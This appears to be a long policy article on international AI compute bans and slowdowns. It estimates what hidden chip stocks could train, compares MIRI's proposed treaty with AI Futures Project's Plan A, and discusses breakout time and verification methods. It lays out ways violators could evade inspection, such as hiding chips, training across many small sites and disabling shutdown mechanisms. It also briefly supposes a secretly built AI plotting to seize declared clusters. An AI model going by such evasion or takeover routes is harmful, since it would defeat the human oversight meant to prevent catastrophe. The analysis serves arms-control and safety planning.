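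Anthropic's chief scientist published the company's loss curve in December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) supports sharing such data but sees drawbacks in using loss as a limit. According to Lorica, Anthropic worries that companies held to a loss limit would put more effort into reinforcement learning, and that they would use the waiting time to find better training methods. A ban that limited training runs but not research would face the second problem too.

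### A secret project with 10,000 chips

Suppose a government hides 10,000 H100s and wants a capability that takes 10²⁸ FLOP with the methods available when the ban begins. That is ten times the highest cap in the proposals. If *t* is the number of years the project takes and *r* is the share of the need that remains after each year of progress, the project finishes when

1.3 × 10²⁶ × t = 10²⁸ × rᵗ

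If methods never improve, *r* is 1 and the project takes 79 years. If the computing power needed falls 20% a year, *r* is 0.8 and the project takes about 9.5 years. If it falls threefold a year, the project takes about 3 years. The table also includes larger and smaller hidden stocks and a tenfold rate. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, mentions rumors that AI companies are achieving tenfold gains.

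| Hidden H100s | Need stays constant | Falls 20% a year | Falls threefold a year | Falls tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 8 years | 3.6 years | 1.5 years | 11 months |
| 10,000 | 79 years | 9.5 years | 3 years | 1.7 years |
| 1,000 | 790 years | 17 years | 4.7 years | 2.5 years |

Finding hidden chips delays a violator less when methods improve quickly. Cutting the hidden stock from 10,000 chips to 1,000 delays the project by about 700 years if methods stand still, but by less than two years if the computing power needed falls threefold a year. Slowing progress from that threefold rate to 20% a year adds more than six years even if all 10,000 chips stay hidden, so it delays the project more than finding 9,000 of them would.

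Extra years also give inspectors more time. If they have a 5% chance each month of finding the project, they have an 84% chance of finding it before it finishes if it takes three years, and a more than 99% chance if it takes 9.5.

The calculation overstates the violator's speed because it counts work from the first year as if the project had used the last year's methods. A developer usually has to settle on most methods before a training run begins. If the computing power needed falls threefold a year, a project that could not change methods midway would finish soonest by waiting about four years and then training for 11 months, for a total of about five years. If it falls 20% a year, the project would wait 13 years and finish after about 17. Waiting also has an advantage for a violator, because stored chips use no electricity and give off no heat.

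The calculation also favors the violator by assuming that its chips never wear out, that they all work on a single run with none set aside for experiments, and that the project immediately learns of every improvement anyone makes. The 10²⁸ FLOP figure is only an illustration, since nobody knows how much computation a dangerous system would take. Dividing the requirement by ten has the same effect as multiplying the number of chips by ten, so a project that needed only 10²⁷ FLOP would match the table's top row with just 10,000 chips.

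### Whether a ban would slow the research

The threefold rate describes a period when companies were hiring researchers, buying more chips every year and publishing many of their methods. A ban on such research would change those conditions. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, informally estimates that worldwide effort on frontier AI research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. He calls the figure speculative and says it depends on whether people expect the law to be enforced.

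If progress slowed in proportion to effort, then with 10% of the old effort the computing power needed would fall about 10% a year, and the project with 10,000 H100s would take 15 years. With 1% of the old effort, it would take 47 years. But progress might slow less than effort does, because many researchers now duplicate one another's work. A government running a secret project could also keep its own research staff at full strength while research elsewhere stopped, and it could still use published ideas that nobody has yet combined or applied at scale.

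Limiting chips alone would probably slow research much less. Barnett, who works at MIRI, examined 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and China's DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he estimated from the original paper how many FLOP the experiments took and how fast the hardware was. About half of the innovations needed less hardware than eight H100s, and about two-thirds needed less than 16, which is MIRI's proposed limit on unmonitored chips. That limit would therefore have put only about a third of them out of reach of a researcher with unmonitored hardware.

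Some of the most important ideas took very little computing power to develop. The experiments behind the transformer, the design that nearly all language models now use, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Eight H100s at 40% utilization could do that in three and a half hours. Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of FLOP. Many of these were faster ways of doing the same calculation, so researchers did not have to train a model to check the results. One of the nine, a method for dividing a large model among many chips, still required hardware roughly as fast as 50 H100s.

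Barnett's figures cover only the experiments that appeared in successful papers. They leave out failed attempts, most later tests on bigger models, anything that companies kept secret, and work that follows pretraining, such as reinforcement learning. Finding these ideas therefore took more computing power than the figures indicate, perhaps much more. But the researchers had plenty of computing power and little reason to conserve it. Under a cap, they could run fewer experiments, stop unpromising ones earlier or let slower hardware run for longer.

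The computing power used to find new ideas is also rising. Among innovations whose FLOP could be measured, the number used grew about 2.5-fold a year, and the speed of the hardware used grew about 2.1-fold. If those trends continued to 2028, the median innovation would take about 10²⁴ FLOP and 1,000 H100s, enough for a strict ban to interfere with it. The trend may mean that researchers have already found the ideas that need little computing power, or only that they used more chips because they had them. Chip limits would slow future research much more in the first case than in the second.

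### Gains that appear only at scale

A stronger reason to think that limits on computing power would slow research is that an idea's benefit can depend on the scale of the model. Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer, two senior Google researchers, said in an interview that Scher cites that an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one. The reverse also happens. Scher reports that Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that several of the most consequential innovations gave different benefits at different training scales. Davidson illustrates this with invented numbers for "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of a model for each piece of text. It might make training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP but four times as efficient at 10²⁵.

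Under a ban, a group limited to small experiments may choose the wrong ideas, or discard good ones, and not find out until it attempts a large run. Part of the threefold rate may also come from the growth of training runs, which makes existing methods look better each year, and a ban would stop most of that growth.

Davidson thinks the second effect is small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and training runs grow little in that time. Even a yearly measurement might exaggerate progress only modestly. Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the previous year's methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match it. The new methods appear to be 3.3 times as efficient, but if the company tested them at the previous year's scale of 10²⁵ FLOP, they might be 2.5 times as efficient. These numbers are also invented, and Davidson asks companies to publish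 the real ones. If the invented numbers were right, a ban that froze the size of training runs would still leave most of the annual improvement in place.

The need to test at scale would hinder small groups much more than governments. A project with 10,000 H100s could run a 10²⁴ FLOP test in about three days, or more than 100 such tests in a year if it did nothing else. A group with 16 H100s would need about five years for one test. The lowest row of the table therefore probably overstates what a small violator could do with its own discoveries, though such a group could still copy methods that others had tested.

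### Whether AI researchers could replace chips

AI systems that do research could do the work of many scientists for a secret project, without the hiring that might expose it. How much this would help depends on whether progress is limited mainly by computing power or by labor. Scher notes that the public evidence is inconclusive and that studies of automated AI research disagree.

The best recent evidence comes from METR's 11-week study of research at Anthropic, summarized in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively attributed around 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. Estimates of the overall speed ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyzed the tests, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR saw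 no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, and warns that a simple extrapolation puts superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounded. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concludes only that a twofold acceleration from added labor rules out the view that a shortage of computing power would block progress almost immediately, and that a shortage could still slow progress later.

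Others doubt that AI labor caused most of the acceleration. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) that OpenAI's models also began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models that reason at length before answering, and nobody attributed that speedup to AI labor. Anthropic's acceleration, which began in late 2025, may simply have come from the same advance in reinforcement learning, made later.

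Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that if AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company would have had good reason to give them more chips for experiments. Accounting for those extra chips reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. Tadepalli concludes that this favors rules restricting the computing power used for research.

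Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which the speed of progress is proportional to

(research labor)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45

The same formula gives a rough estimate of how fast a secret project could progress by itself. Suppose it has as much research labor as a leading company but only 1% of the computing power. A stock of 10,000 H100s is about 1% of what one of the largest data centers holds. By the formula, the project would progress at about an eighth of the company's pace. If the company could cut the computing power needed threefold a year, the secret project could cut it by only about 13% a year, and its 10²⁸ FLOP system would take 13 years instead of three.

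If AI multiplied the project's research labor by ten, the project would move at nearly half the company's pace and take about five and a half years to build the system. To match the company's pace, it would need about 43 times as much labor as it started with. These calculations still favor the project, because they count the same chips twice, once for experiments and once for the final training run. Running AI systems as researchers also takes chips, so a project with a small stock would have to choose between running more of them and testing their ideas.

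The formula also assumes that enough labor can always make up for missing chips, which nobody has tested at such extremes. Anthropic had plenty of computing power throughout METR's study, so the results are good evidence that AI can speed up a well-equipped laboratory, but much weaker evidence about one with 1% of the equipment.

### A head start from published models

A violator could start with a model that has already been trained. Many developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model or train it further. Epoch AI found that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less on several measures. Larger open models would give a violator a better starting point but need more hardware.

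The value of this head start depends on how much compute a published model saves. If it saved 90% of the 10²⁸ FLOP in the example, 10,000 H100s would finish in about eight years without better methods, or a year and a half if the compute needed fell threefold each year. If it saved half, the project would take 40 years without better methods, or about two and a half with the same threefold yearly fall. The actual saving could be smaller, because a model designed for today's abilities may be a poor starting point for a much more capable one.

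A violator could also use published models to do some of the research, such as writing code, running experiments and producing training data. Inspectors could interview a few thousand human specialists, but they could not check every copy of a downloaded model. Scher warns that AI systems are easy to copy and considerably harder to detect than human researchers, especially when they are small enough to run on consumer hardware.

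A ban could stop this head start from growing by forbidding the release of stronger models, but it could not take back the ones already published. Violators would therefore probably be better equipped under a ban that began in 2028 than under one that began in 2027, even if they had the same number of hidden chips.

### Training across many small sites

The estimates of what inspectors can find assume that a violator keeps its chips together. Training usually requires fast connections among chips, so scattering them would make them much less useful. Researchers are reducing that loss with methods that let distant sites exchange data less often. Barnett warns that further progress could significantly challenge limits on large training runs, and Scher cites this work as an example of research that a ban might forbid because it would weaken verification.

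If such methods worked well enough, the largest site that inspectors could miss would no longer limit the size of a secret project. A violator could divide 10,000 H100s among 100 sites, each small enough that outsiders would hardly ever find it. Even if scattering the chips wasted half of their computing power, the project in the example would take only about three and a half years instead of three, assuming the computing power needed falls threefold a year.

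Dispersal would help small private groups less than it would help a government, because they would have to trust one another and keep their chips working on the same model for months or years. A government could organize this more easily, but it would have to staff and conceal 100 sites. If inspectors had just a 1% chance each year of noticing any given site, and the chances were independent, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one within a year and a 97% chance within three and a half years. Since the sites would have to exchange data throughout the training run, finding one could also lead inspectors to the others.

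## Estimates of what a secret AI project could achieve under a ban

How long a secret project would take depends mainly on how many chips it has and how quickly its methods improve. Nobody can measure either for a ban that doesn't exist yet, so researchers have had to guess. The two most developed guesses come from small teams with strong views about what governments should do, and both teams say their guesses are very uncertain.

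### How many chips would stay hidden

Scher, in a post for MIRI, guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring under the treaty his group drafted. Some owners would hide chips before the treaty took effect. Others might buy up gaming chips and modify them for AI, though he thinks inspectors would easily notice that. He gives no calculation for either end of the range. Its upper end is below Epoch AI's median estimate of the chips already smuggled into China, so he must expect that many of those would be found under a ban.

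The other estimate comes from *AI 2040*, a long scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in July 2026. It describes, year by year, an agreement the group recommends and calls Plan A. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race. They audit each other's data centers, make all AI research public and let AI advance gradually until superintelligence arrives in 2040. Plan A is a slowdown, not a ban, but the group faced the same question about hidden chips.

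China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of cheating, according to an 80% range that a reader quotes in the discussion of AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*. The estimate assumes that China's government began diverting chips a year before the agreement, and that both it and the American inspectors did their work competently. The median was 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that someone discovers the project later. The Plan A story assumes a smaller diversion of about 500,000 H100-equivalents, when the world has about 200 million.

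American agencies might strongly suspect such a diversion without being able to prove it unambiguously, and suspicion alone can cause a political failure.

Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote small parts of the scenario, reports in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that inspectors could trace 98.5% of existing chips, leaving 1.5% hidden. In a world with 200 million H100-equivalents, 3 million would be hidden, which is twice the group's median and slightly above the top of its range.

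MIRI's range is much lower than Plan A's, mostly because the two estimates apply to world chip stocks of different sizes. Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and MIRI's range is 0.05% to 2.5% of that, so the two groups roughly agree about the share that would stay hidden. If they are right, a later ban would leave more chips hidden. A government that hid 1% of the world's chips would have had 200,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and would have 2 million in the scenario's 2029.

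### What those chips could train

The table assumes, as before, that chips run at 40% of their rated speed and all work on a single training run. The Plan A percentages are shares of the scenario's 200 million H100-equivalents.

| Estimate | Hidden H100-equivalents | FLOP in a year | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, low end | 10,000 | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 3 days | 8 years |
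| Plan A, low end (0.1%) | 200,000 | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | 3.5 hours | 5 months |
| MIRI, high end, and Plan A's story | 500,000 | 6.3 × 10²⁷ | 1.4 hours | 2 months |
| Plan A, median | 1.5 million | 1.9 × 10²⁸ | 28 minutes | 19 days |
| Plan A, high end (1.4%) | 2.8 million | 3.5 × 10²⁸ | 15 minutes | 10 days |

In a year, the smallest of these stocks, 10,000 chips, could perform about 130 times as many FLOP as MIRI's cap allows for one training run, and 500,000 chips, the top of MIRI's range, could perform about 6,300 times as many. To reach the loosest proposed cap, 10²⁷ FLOP, 10,000 hidden chips would need eight years and 500,000 would need two months. MIRI's low cap leaves a wide margin, but by MIRI's own guess the hidden stock could use up much of it within a year.

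MIRI's plan therefore has to combine finding chips with slowing the research that makes each chip more useful and catching the secret projects that remain.

Scher thinks research may depend on surprisingly few people. He guesses that if the top 500 researchers stopped working on frontier AI, methods would improve at perhaps a third of the current rate. This slowdown would delay a project with few hidden chips much more than one with many. With 10,000 chips, the 10²⁸ FLOP project in the previous section would take three years if methods kept improving threefold a year, and nearly seven at a third of that rate. With 500,000 chips, the same slowdown would lengthen the project from about nine months to 13, and stopping all progress would lengthen it to 19.

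The guess about 500 people also assumes that people do the research, which METR's study of Anthropic suggests is becoming less true.

To make it harder for violators to test new methods on monitored chips, MIRI would require anyone who trains a model with more than 10²² FLOP to give inspectors the code. The inspectors, probably using software, would check that the code used only methods on an approved list. A secret project would then have to test its ideas on its own hardware.

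One reader of Scher's post asked about Latin American drug cartels, which have a lot of money and an interest in unusual weapons, and which governments have failed to defeat. The reader expected a ban to leave many chips useless and some AI researchers willing to defect. MIRI replied that the chips would still have a legal market, because its treaty lets people run existing models on monitored chips. MIRI also expects governments to crack down on smuggling, and researchers to face strong social pressure not to join a cartel. At 2025 prices, though, 10,000 H100s would cost about $300 million, and a cartel might well afford several times that on a black market. It would have more trouble keeping the chips running unnoticed with the few experts it could recruit.

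Scher's argument about catching what remains relies heavily on how frightened world leaders would be. If they believed superintelligence would probably kill everyone, he argues, they would spend billions of dollars to improve weak inspections and insist on more intrusive ones if those failed. They would also threaten to destroy the AI infrastructure of any country that could not prove it was complying. Such threats might deter a small country, but they are less convincing between the United States and China, for the reasons given earlier.

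### How slowly a small project would move

The AI Futures Project is relatively calm about hidden chips because of how much it estimates a shortage of computing power would slow research. It focuses on the "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems build better AI systems at an accelerating pace. Its best guess is that a developer with a tenth of the computing power would take six times as long to go through this period, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8 times.

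In a comment under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a member of the team estimated that a secret project would have about a thirtieth of the computing power that the leading companies had before the agreement. If the sixfold slowdown for every tenfold cut in computing power also holds for intermediate cuts, the project would need about 14 years, with a range of 6 to 22, to complete a stage that took a leading company one year.

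In the scenario, companies would build superintelligence in about 2031 if there were no agreement. In the branch where China cheats, its hidden project would apparently need until about 2044, according to a reader who worked out the dates and found them baffling. The scenario's brief explanation for why one year's work would take more than ten is that the project has 500,000 H100-equivalents, while the rest of the world had put about 100 million into AI research.

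The answer depends heavily on whether a project with fewer chips also has less labor. For a project with a thirtieth of the chips and the same amount of labor, Ryan Greenblatt's formula from the previous section gives a slowdown of only 4.6 times. Greenblatt also co-wrote Plan A, and his figure doesn't necessarily conflict with Plan A's. Once AI systems do most of the research, a project that is short of chips is also short of workers, and if labor shrank in step with the chips, the same formula would give a slowdown of 30 times. The actual slowdown depends on how much work human researchers and small models could still do. The AI Futures Project attributes most of its own uncertainty to how fast methods are improving now.

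The same comment gives the team's overall odds: about a 10% chance that a secret project would reach AI better than top human experts, undetected, before 2040, and about a 50% chance that the agreement would collapse or seriously weaken by then. By these estimates, political failure is about five times as likely as technical failure. Neither estimate comes from a record of past cases, and team members disagreed about secret projects while writing.

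Readers have raised two objections to the 10% figure. The first is that Plan A publishes all AI research, so a secret project could copy it. Plan A accepts that methods spread, but would have companies make most of their progress with larger training runs, because a secret project can't copy chips. The second objection is that the project could use the best legal models for its research. Plan A expects this to be very difficult, since monitors would see what those models were doing.

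The other objection is that a secret project might find a completely different design. A common rough estimate puts the human brain at the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, about the rated speed of one H100. A stock of 1.5 million H100s could therefore match more than a million brains if someone discovered how to use the chips as efficiently as a brain. The team replied that researchers have long thought about brain-like designs without success, and that such leaps seem to be rare in projects with little computing power. This is reasonable for a ten-year ban, but less so for a longer one. For example, a 1% chance of such a discovery each year would add up to about 10% over ten years and 26% over 30.

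### Whether the chips would last

A project that takes 14 years needs chips that last 14 years, or a supply of new ones. Scher expects the hidden stock to shrink as chips burn out and inspectors find more of them, but he knows of no good estimate of how long AI chips last. Some people assume that most chips fail after about five years of use.

If a tenth of the remaining chips in a hidden stock failed each year, the violator would have 59% of its chips after five years and 23% after 14. Over those 14 years, they would do about as much work as an undamaged stock could do in seven. If every chip instead failed at five years, a 14-year project would stop little more than a third of the way through. Chip failures could therefore prevent the slow projects that Plan A describes from succeeding, though they would hardly affect a project that finished in two years.

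Wear alone would not make a hidden stock of chips less dangerous over time. If a violator lost 10% of its chips in a year, but better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result by two-thirds, it could still do much more than it could a year earlier. But if a ban slowed research so much that the computing power needed fell only 10% a year, the loss of chips would cancel out the gain from better methods. A violator could also keep some chips switched off as spares, which would presumably age more slowly.

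Replacement chips would be easier to get in a slowdown. In Plan A, the world's computing power grows about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033, to roughly 20 billion H100-equivalents. Diverting one chip in 40,000 at that point would replace all 500,000. Under a ban that closed the chip factories, a violator would have only the chips it had already hidden.

### The same project in a slowdown and in a halt

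The two camps disagree most sharply about how much a given number of hidden chips would matter. In Plan A, 500,000 H100-equivalents are 1/400 of the world's computing power at the start. If the hidden stock stayed the same size, it would be about 1/40,000 by 2033 and 1/4,000,000 by 2040. The secret project improves, but the declared projects improve faster, and governments can use them to defend themselves. A slowdown can therefore tolerate a hidden stock up to a certain share of the world's chips, whereas in a full halt the declared projects stand still, so the hidden stock has to stay below a fixed number.

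The AI Futures Project calls a full halt Plan S. It is sympathetic to the plan but, as Zvi Mowshowitz explains, expects a halt to be unstable and hard to get governments to accept. Secret projects are one of its concerns. In one hypothetical scenario, the world dismantles its chip industry in 2030. By 2040 people are used to living without it, and talks on how to restart AI safely have stalled. Meanwhile, a government with 100,000 hidden chips has made its AI methods ten to a hundred times as efficient. It might be a few years from automating AI research, with nobody ahead of it. Under Plan A, the same 100,000 chips would give it very little advantage.

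Astral Codex Ten reports that, by the AI Futures Project's calculations, a project with the hidden 1.5% would need somewhat more than a decade to win a decisive advantage. Alexander concludes that an agreement should achieve its purpose within about a decade, both because of this and because treaties rarely last. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, broke down in 2023 and expired in 2026.

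Supporters of a halt think a hidden project in such a world would be much easier to notice and stop. One of them estimates a more than 70% chance that spies would discover a project with 100,000 chips. Governments that had already destroyed their own chip-making machines would then probably bomb it. By the deterrence condition, a 70% chance of detection deters any government whose gain from undetected cheating is less than 2.3 times its loss if caught.

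They also point out that a halted world would have few of the robots, drones and chips that a secretly built AI would need to overpower anyone, whereas under Plan A they would already exist. Under Plan A, a secret project with a slightly better AI than anyone else's could plot to seize a few percent of the world's huge declared clusters and connect its model to them and to robots that others had built.

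Plan A also includes a halt. In the mid-2030s, the two governments hold AI at roughly the level of the best human experts while companies use it to work out how to make more capable systems safe. Because the declared projects' models stop improving during those years, a secret project could catch up in ability. The declared projects would then have to rely on having far more copies of their models.

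Which arrangement tolerates more cheating depends on how much more likely detection is under a halt. If spies found 70% of secret projects in time, an undetected project could have a one in three chance of success, and the total risk would still match the 10% that Plan A accepts. If spies found only 20%, an undetected project's chance would have to stay below one in eight. Nobody has good evidence for either detection rate, and one Plan A author does not think it is obvious which arrangement tolerates more cheating.

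Secret projects are not the main consideration for some advocates of a halt. Nate Soares of MIRI, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, doubts that people working with AI systems would figure out how to make superintelligence safe. He would welcome Plan A mostly as a chance to gather evidence that could persuade leaders to stop.

### More chips, and a faster breakdown

In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Davidson raises a different objection to Plan A. He argues that a slowdown that keeps adding chips makes secret projects less of a threat but the collapse of the agreement far more dangerous. He compares the growing stock of computing power to firewood piling up inside a city that is trying to keep a fire out.

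The scenario's computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Davidson assumes that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would then take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. These figures depend on the fivefold ratio. With a ratio of 3.5, the low end of the AI Futures Project's range, the explosion would take a month in 2033 and two or three days in 2040, which would still leave very little time for diplomacy.

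While the agreement held, companies would publish methods that it forbade them to use, and a government that broke it could apply all of them at once. More companies and countries would also have enough chips for a fast intelligence explosion. Davidson grants that none of this matters much if a race would almost certainly have killed everyone. But if the risk without an agreement was only 10%, perhaps because a chip shortage would have kept progress slow, Plan A could make things much worse when it failed.

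This changes which violations an agreement can tolerate. As declared data centers grow, cheating inside them matters more and a hidden stock of fixed size matters less. Suppose inspectors want a 90% chance of catching a forbidden project within the first half of its run. They need about a 32% chance of noticing it each month if the project takes a year, or a 28% chance each day if it takes two weeks.

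### Data centers within a rival's reach

Plan A tries to ensure that nobody could gain from breaking the agreement. The United States would put nearly all its data centers in Mongolia, where China could easily destroy them, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also need regular coded messages from the other country to keep working. If either side cheated, the other would stop sending the messages and bomb the cheater's data centers. Plan A calls this mutually assured compute destruction. It is a planned version of the sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang predicted would happen without any treaty.

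Forethought's critique gives three reasons the threat might not work. Inspectors might take days to detect a violation, and by then the intelligence explosion could be over or the cheater could have copied its models elsewhere. The cheater might also defend its data centers, for example by flying in troops and disabling the shutdown mechanism beforehand. With a third power such as Europe, the United States would also have to trust China to destroy some of Europe's data centers.

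Davidson worries most that the victim of cheating would choose not to retaliate. In nuclear deterrence, a country holds back from attacking because it expects an attack in return, and here the victim would hold back for the same reason. If the United States cheated and China bombed its data centers, China would lose its own. It would also lose much of its economy, because both sides would have to destroy chip factories and robots to prevent quick rebuilding. China might even end up further behind, because the agreement lets countries store their older chips beyond a rival's reach, and the United States owns most of those. Destroying all the other chips would cut China's computing power from about half of America's to a tenth.

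A second critic doubts that governments would sign up. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that radar can confirm a missile launch within minutes, whereas experts could disagree about whether AI research had taken a dangerous turn. The plan also has no procedure for settling such disputes before they lead to destruction, apart from the two leaders bargaining and threatening each other. And a government could use the threat of destruction for other purposes. If China's economy came to depend less on AI chips than America's did, China might benefit from destroying everyone's chips. One of the plan's authors replied that they had debated how much structure to propose, that they would gladly adopt a better procedure, and that even the loose version improves on the present situation. Another reader remarked that Canadian voters might object to hosting China's data centers, which the plan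 would put in Canada because America could easily bomb them there.

Davidson would instead start by freezing the number of chips and letting methods improve slowly. Such an agreement would remain easier to pause. It would also be easier to correct, because governments would be more willing to build extra data centers later than to tear down ones they already had.

The drawback of freezing the stock of declared chips is that a secret project would keep the same share of the world's computing power while new methods kept leaking to it. To reduce this risk, Davidson suggests tighter security, methods that work only at a large scale, and software designed to run badly on the hardware that secret projects are likely to have. He leans toward freezing chips first but is not sure which approach is safer. A full ban would, at least in principle, stop growth in chips and progress in methods, so it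 would give up both the larger lead over secret projects and the benefits of better methods.

### A supervised project to follow the cheats

The longer a ban lasted, the less anyone would know about what a hidden project could do. After ten years without frontier research, inspectors might not be able to tell how serious a threat 50,000 missing chips posed. Some people have therefore proposed that the ban's own inspectorate run a closely supervised "shadow" project. It would get only as many chips as a secret project might have, and its progress would show roughly how far a violator could have come.

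In his post for MIRI, Scher is ambivalent about the idea. Sometimes it seems self-defeating to him, because the inspectors would be building the thing they feared in case somebody else was. At other times it looks to him like ordinary security testing, in which a company pays people to break into its own systems. He notes that if international supervision could make such work safe, the world would need supervised development instead of a ban. But he also thinks it would be bad to know nothing about a possible rival for decades, and he leaves the decision to the negotiators.

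The project's managers would also need to decide how many chips to use, and MIRI's guess ranges from 10,000 to 500,000. Using 10,000 might wrongly reassure everyone, while using 500,000 might produce a dangerous system that no violator could have built. A good team would discover better methods, and if those leaked, the project would help the violators it was meant to track. Governments might accuse one another of using the project as a cover for their own research.

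A more limited version could avoid some of this. The inspectors could stop well short of the dangerous level and measure only how much computing power known capabilities now require. If a task that took 10²⁴ FLOP when the ban began took 3 × 10²³ a few years later, they would know the hidden stock had become about three times as useful, and could lower the training cap or search for smaller sites. They would learn less about sudden breakthroughs, which they would most want to know about.

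## What verification would need to catch

To judge whether their methods are good enough, inspectors need to know how large a violation they must find, how likely they must be to find it, and how soon. Nuclear inspectors have had figures for all three since the 1970s, but nobody has agreed on any for AI. The working draft *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* includes an open question for readers about what scale of secret training would defeat a slowdown treaty.

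AI proposals also tend to mix two kinds of nuclear verification, according to *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026). In the first, the IAEA looks inside a state for timely signs that someone has diverted a significant quantity of nuclear material from civilian use. In the second, used in arms control, each state judges whether its rival's observed behavior fits their agreement. A ban would need both, because inspectors would audit declared data centers while the United States and China watched each other for secret projects.

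### Breakout time

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran set its limits by working backward from "breakout time", the time Iran would need to enrich enough uranium for one bomb. A proposal from September 2026 would do the same for AI, defining breakout time as how long a skilled, well-funded team would need to get from the AI that the ban permits to a dangerous capability, such as carrying out AI research without human help. Even a harmless model would be too advanced to permit if a violator could get from it to a dangerous one before anyone noticed.

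The proposal calls for a breakout time of at least two to three years because estimates of AI progress are uncertain. A limit meant to give three years might give only one, which would still leave governments time to act, whereas a limit meant to give one year might give only four months. The ban's managers could lengthen breakout time by cutting the number of chips an owner may hold or by withdrawing the most capable models, and could tighten either limit if better methods leaked.

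Breakout time links the three numbers that inspectors need. Suppose other states take six months to stop a project after finding it, and inspectors want a 90% chance of finding it in time. If they have a 10% chance of noticing it each month, they need 22 months to reach 90%, so breakout time must be at least 28 months. The significant quantity for chips is then the number that would let a violator finish in exactly that time:

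N = (D × rᵀ) / (1.26 × 10²² × T)

Here *T* is the breakout time in years, *D* is the FLOP needed for a dangerous system using the methods available when the ban begins, and *r* is the fraction of that requirement left after each year of algorithmic progress. The other figure is the number of FLOP one H100 can perform in a year. The table uses the earlier illustrative value of *D*, 10²⁸ FLOP.

| Chance of noticing the project each month | Breakout time needed | Significant quantity if the need falls threefold a year | Significant quantity if it falls 20% a year |
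|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17 months | 120,000 H100s | 410,000 H100s |
| 10% | 28 months | 26,000 H100s | 200,000 H100s |
| 5% | 51 months | 1,700 H100s | 72,000 H100s |

If a dangerous system took only 10²⁷ FLOP, every quantity would be a tenth as large. At the threefold rate, the number of chips would fall from 26,000 to fewer than 9,000 a year later.

If inspectors are less likely to notice a project each month, it can run longer before they find it, so they need to be able to notice smaller projects. With fast algorithmic progress, a 5% monthly chance of detection is enough only if it holds for projects as small as 1,700 chips, which draw less than 2 MW and which outsiders often miss. The middle row, 26,000 chips, is more realistic. A site that size draws about 26 MW, and outsiders begin to miss ordinary sites only at about 10 MW, though a government might manage to conceal a larger one.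 The rest of this section uses 26,000 chips as its example.

### Tracking chips and checking their use

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), separates checks on declared work from the search for undeclared work. Inspectors must confirm that declared models and their outputs were produced as the owner claims, that known data centers are doing no undeclared work, and that nobody has a hidden data center or a large scattered collection of chips.

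*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends ruling out hidden data centers by tracking chips instead of searching for buildings. Inspectors would count the existing chips, install cameras to check that they stay in place, and track new chips from the factory.

A shortfall of 26,000 is 0.13% of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, so the count would have to be right to within about one chip in 800. Random checks could detect a shortfall this small among registered chips. If 26,000 of 20 million registered chips had disappeared, inspectors who asked to see 1,800 chosen at random would have a 90% chance of picking at least one missing chip. Owners would have innocent explanations for some absences, such as breakdowns and repairs, and inspectors would have to check these.

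Random checks can't find a chip that was never registered. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, inspectors fail to trace 1.5% of existing chips, more than ten times the shortfall this standard allows. The initial count would therefore probably be the weakest part of the system. A ban that began with an accurate count could rely much less on finding secret sites later.

### What each of the six layers could reveal

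Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification, designed to catch violations that use thousands of chips for several months. Three layers are technical and three rely on people.

Security features built into AI chips could log what each chip did. In principle this is the most precise layer, and could reveal one forbidden job on one chip. But both countries would have to trust hardware that at least one of them did not make. The *System overview* draft advises against even trying to build such chips. Nuclear researchers have spent three decades trying to make electronics that two rivals can both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple devices. Owners might also have to replace their existing insecure chips.

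Network taps record data as it travels between chips, or in and out of a group of servers. In the *System overview* design, the tap sends inspectors only a hash, a short code that identifies the data without revealing it. Inspectors later choose some hashes at random. The owner must then produce the matching data inside a sealed facility, where each side's computers rerun the work and compare the results.

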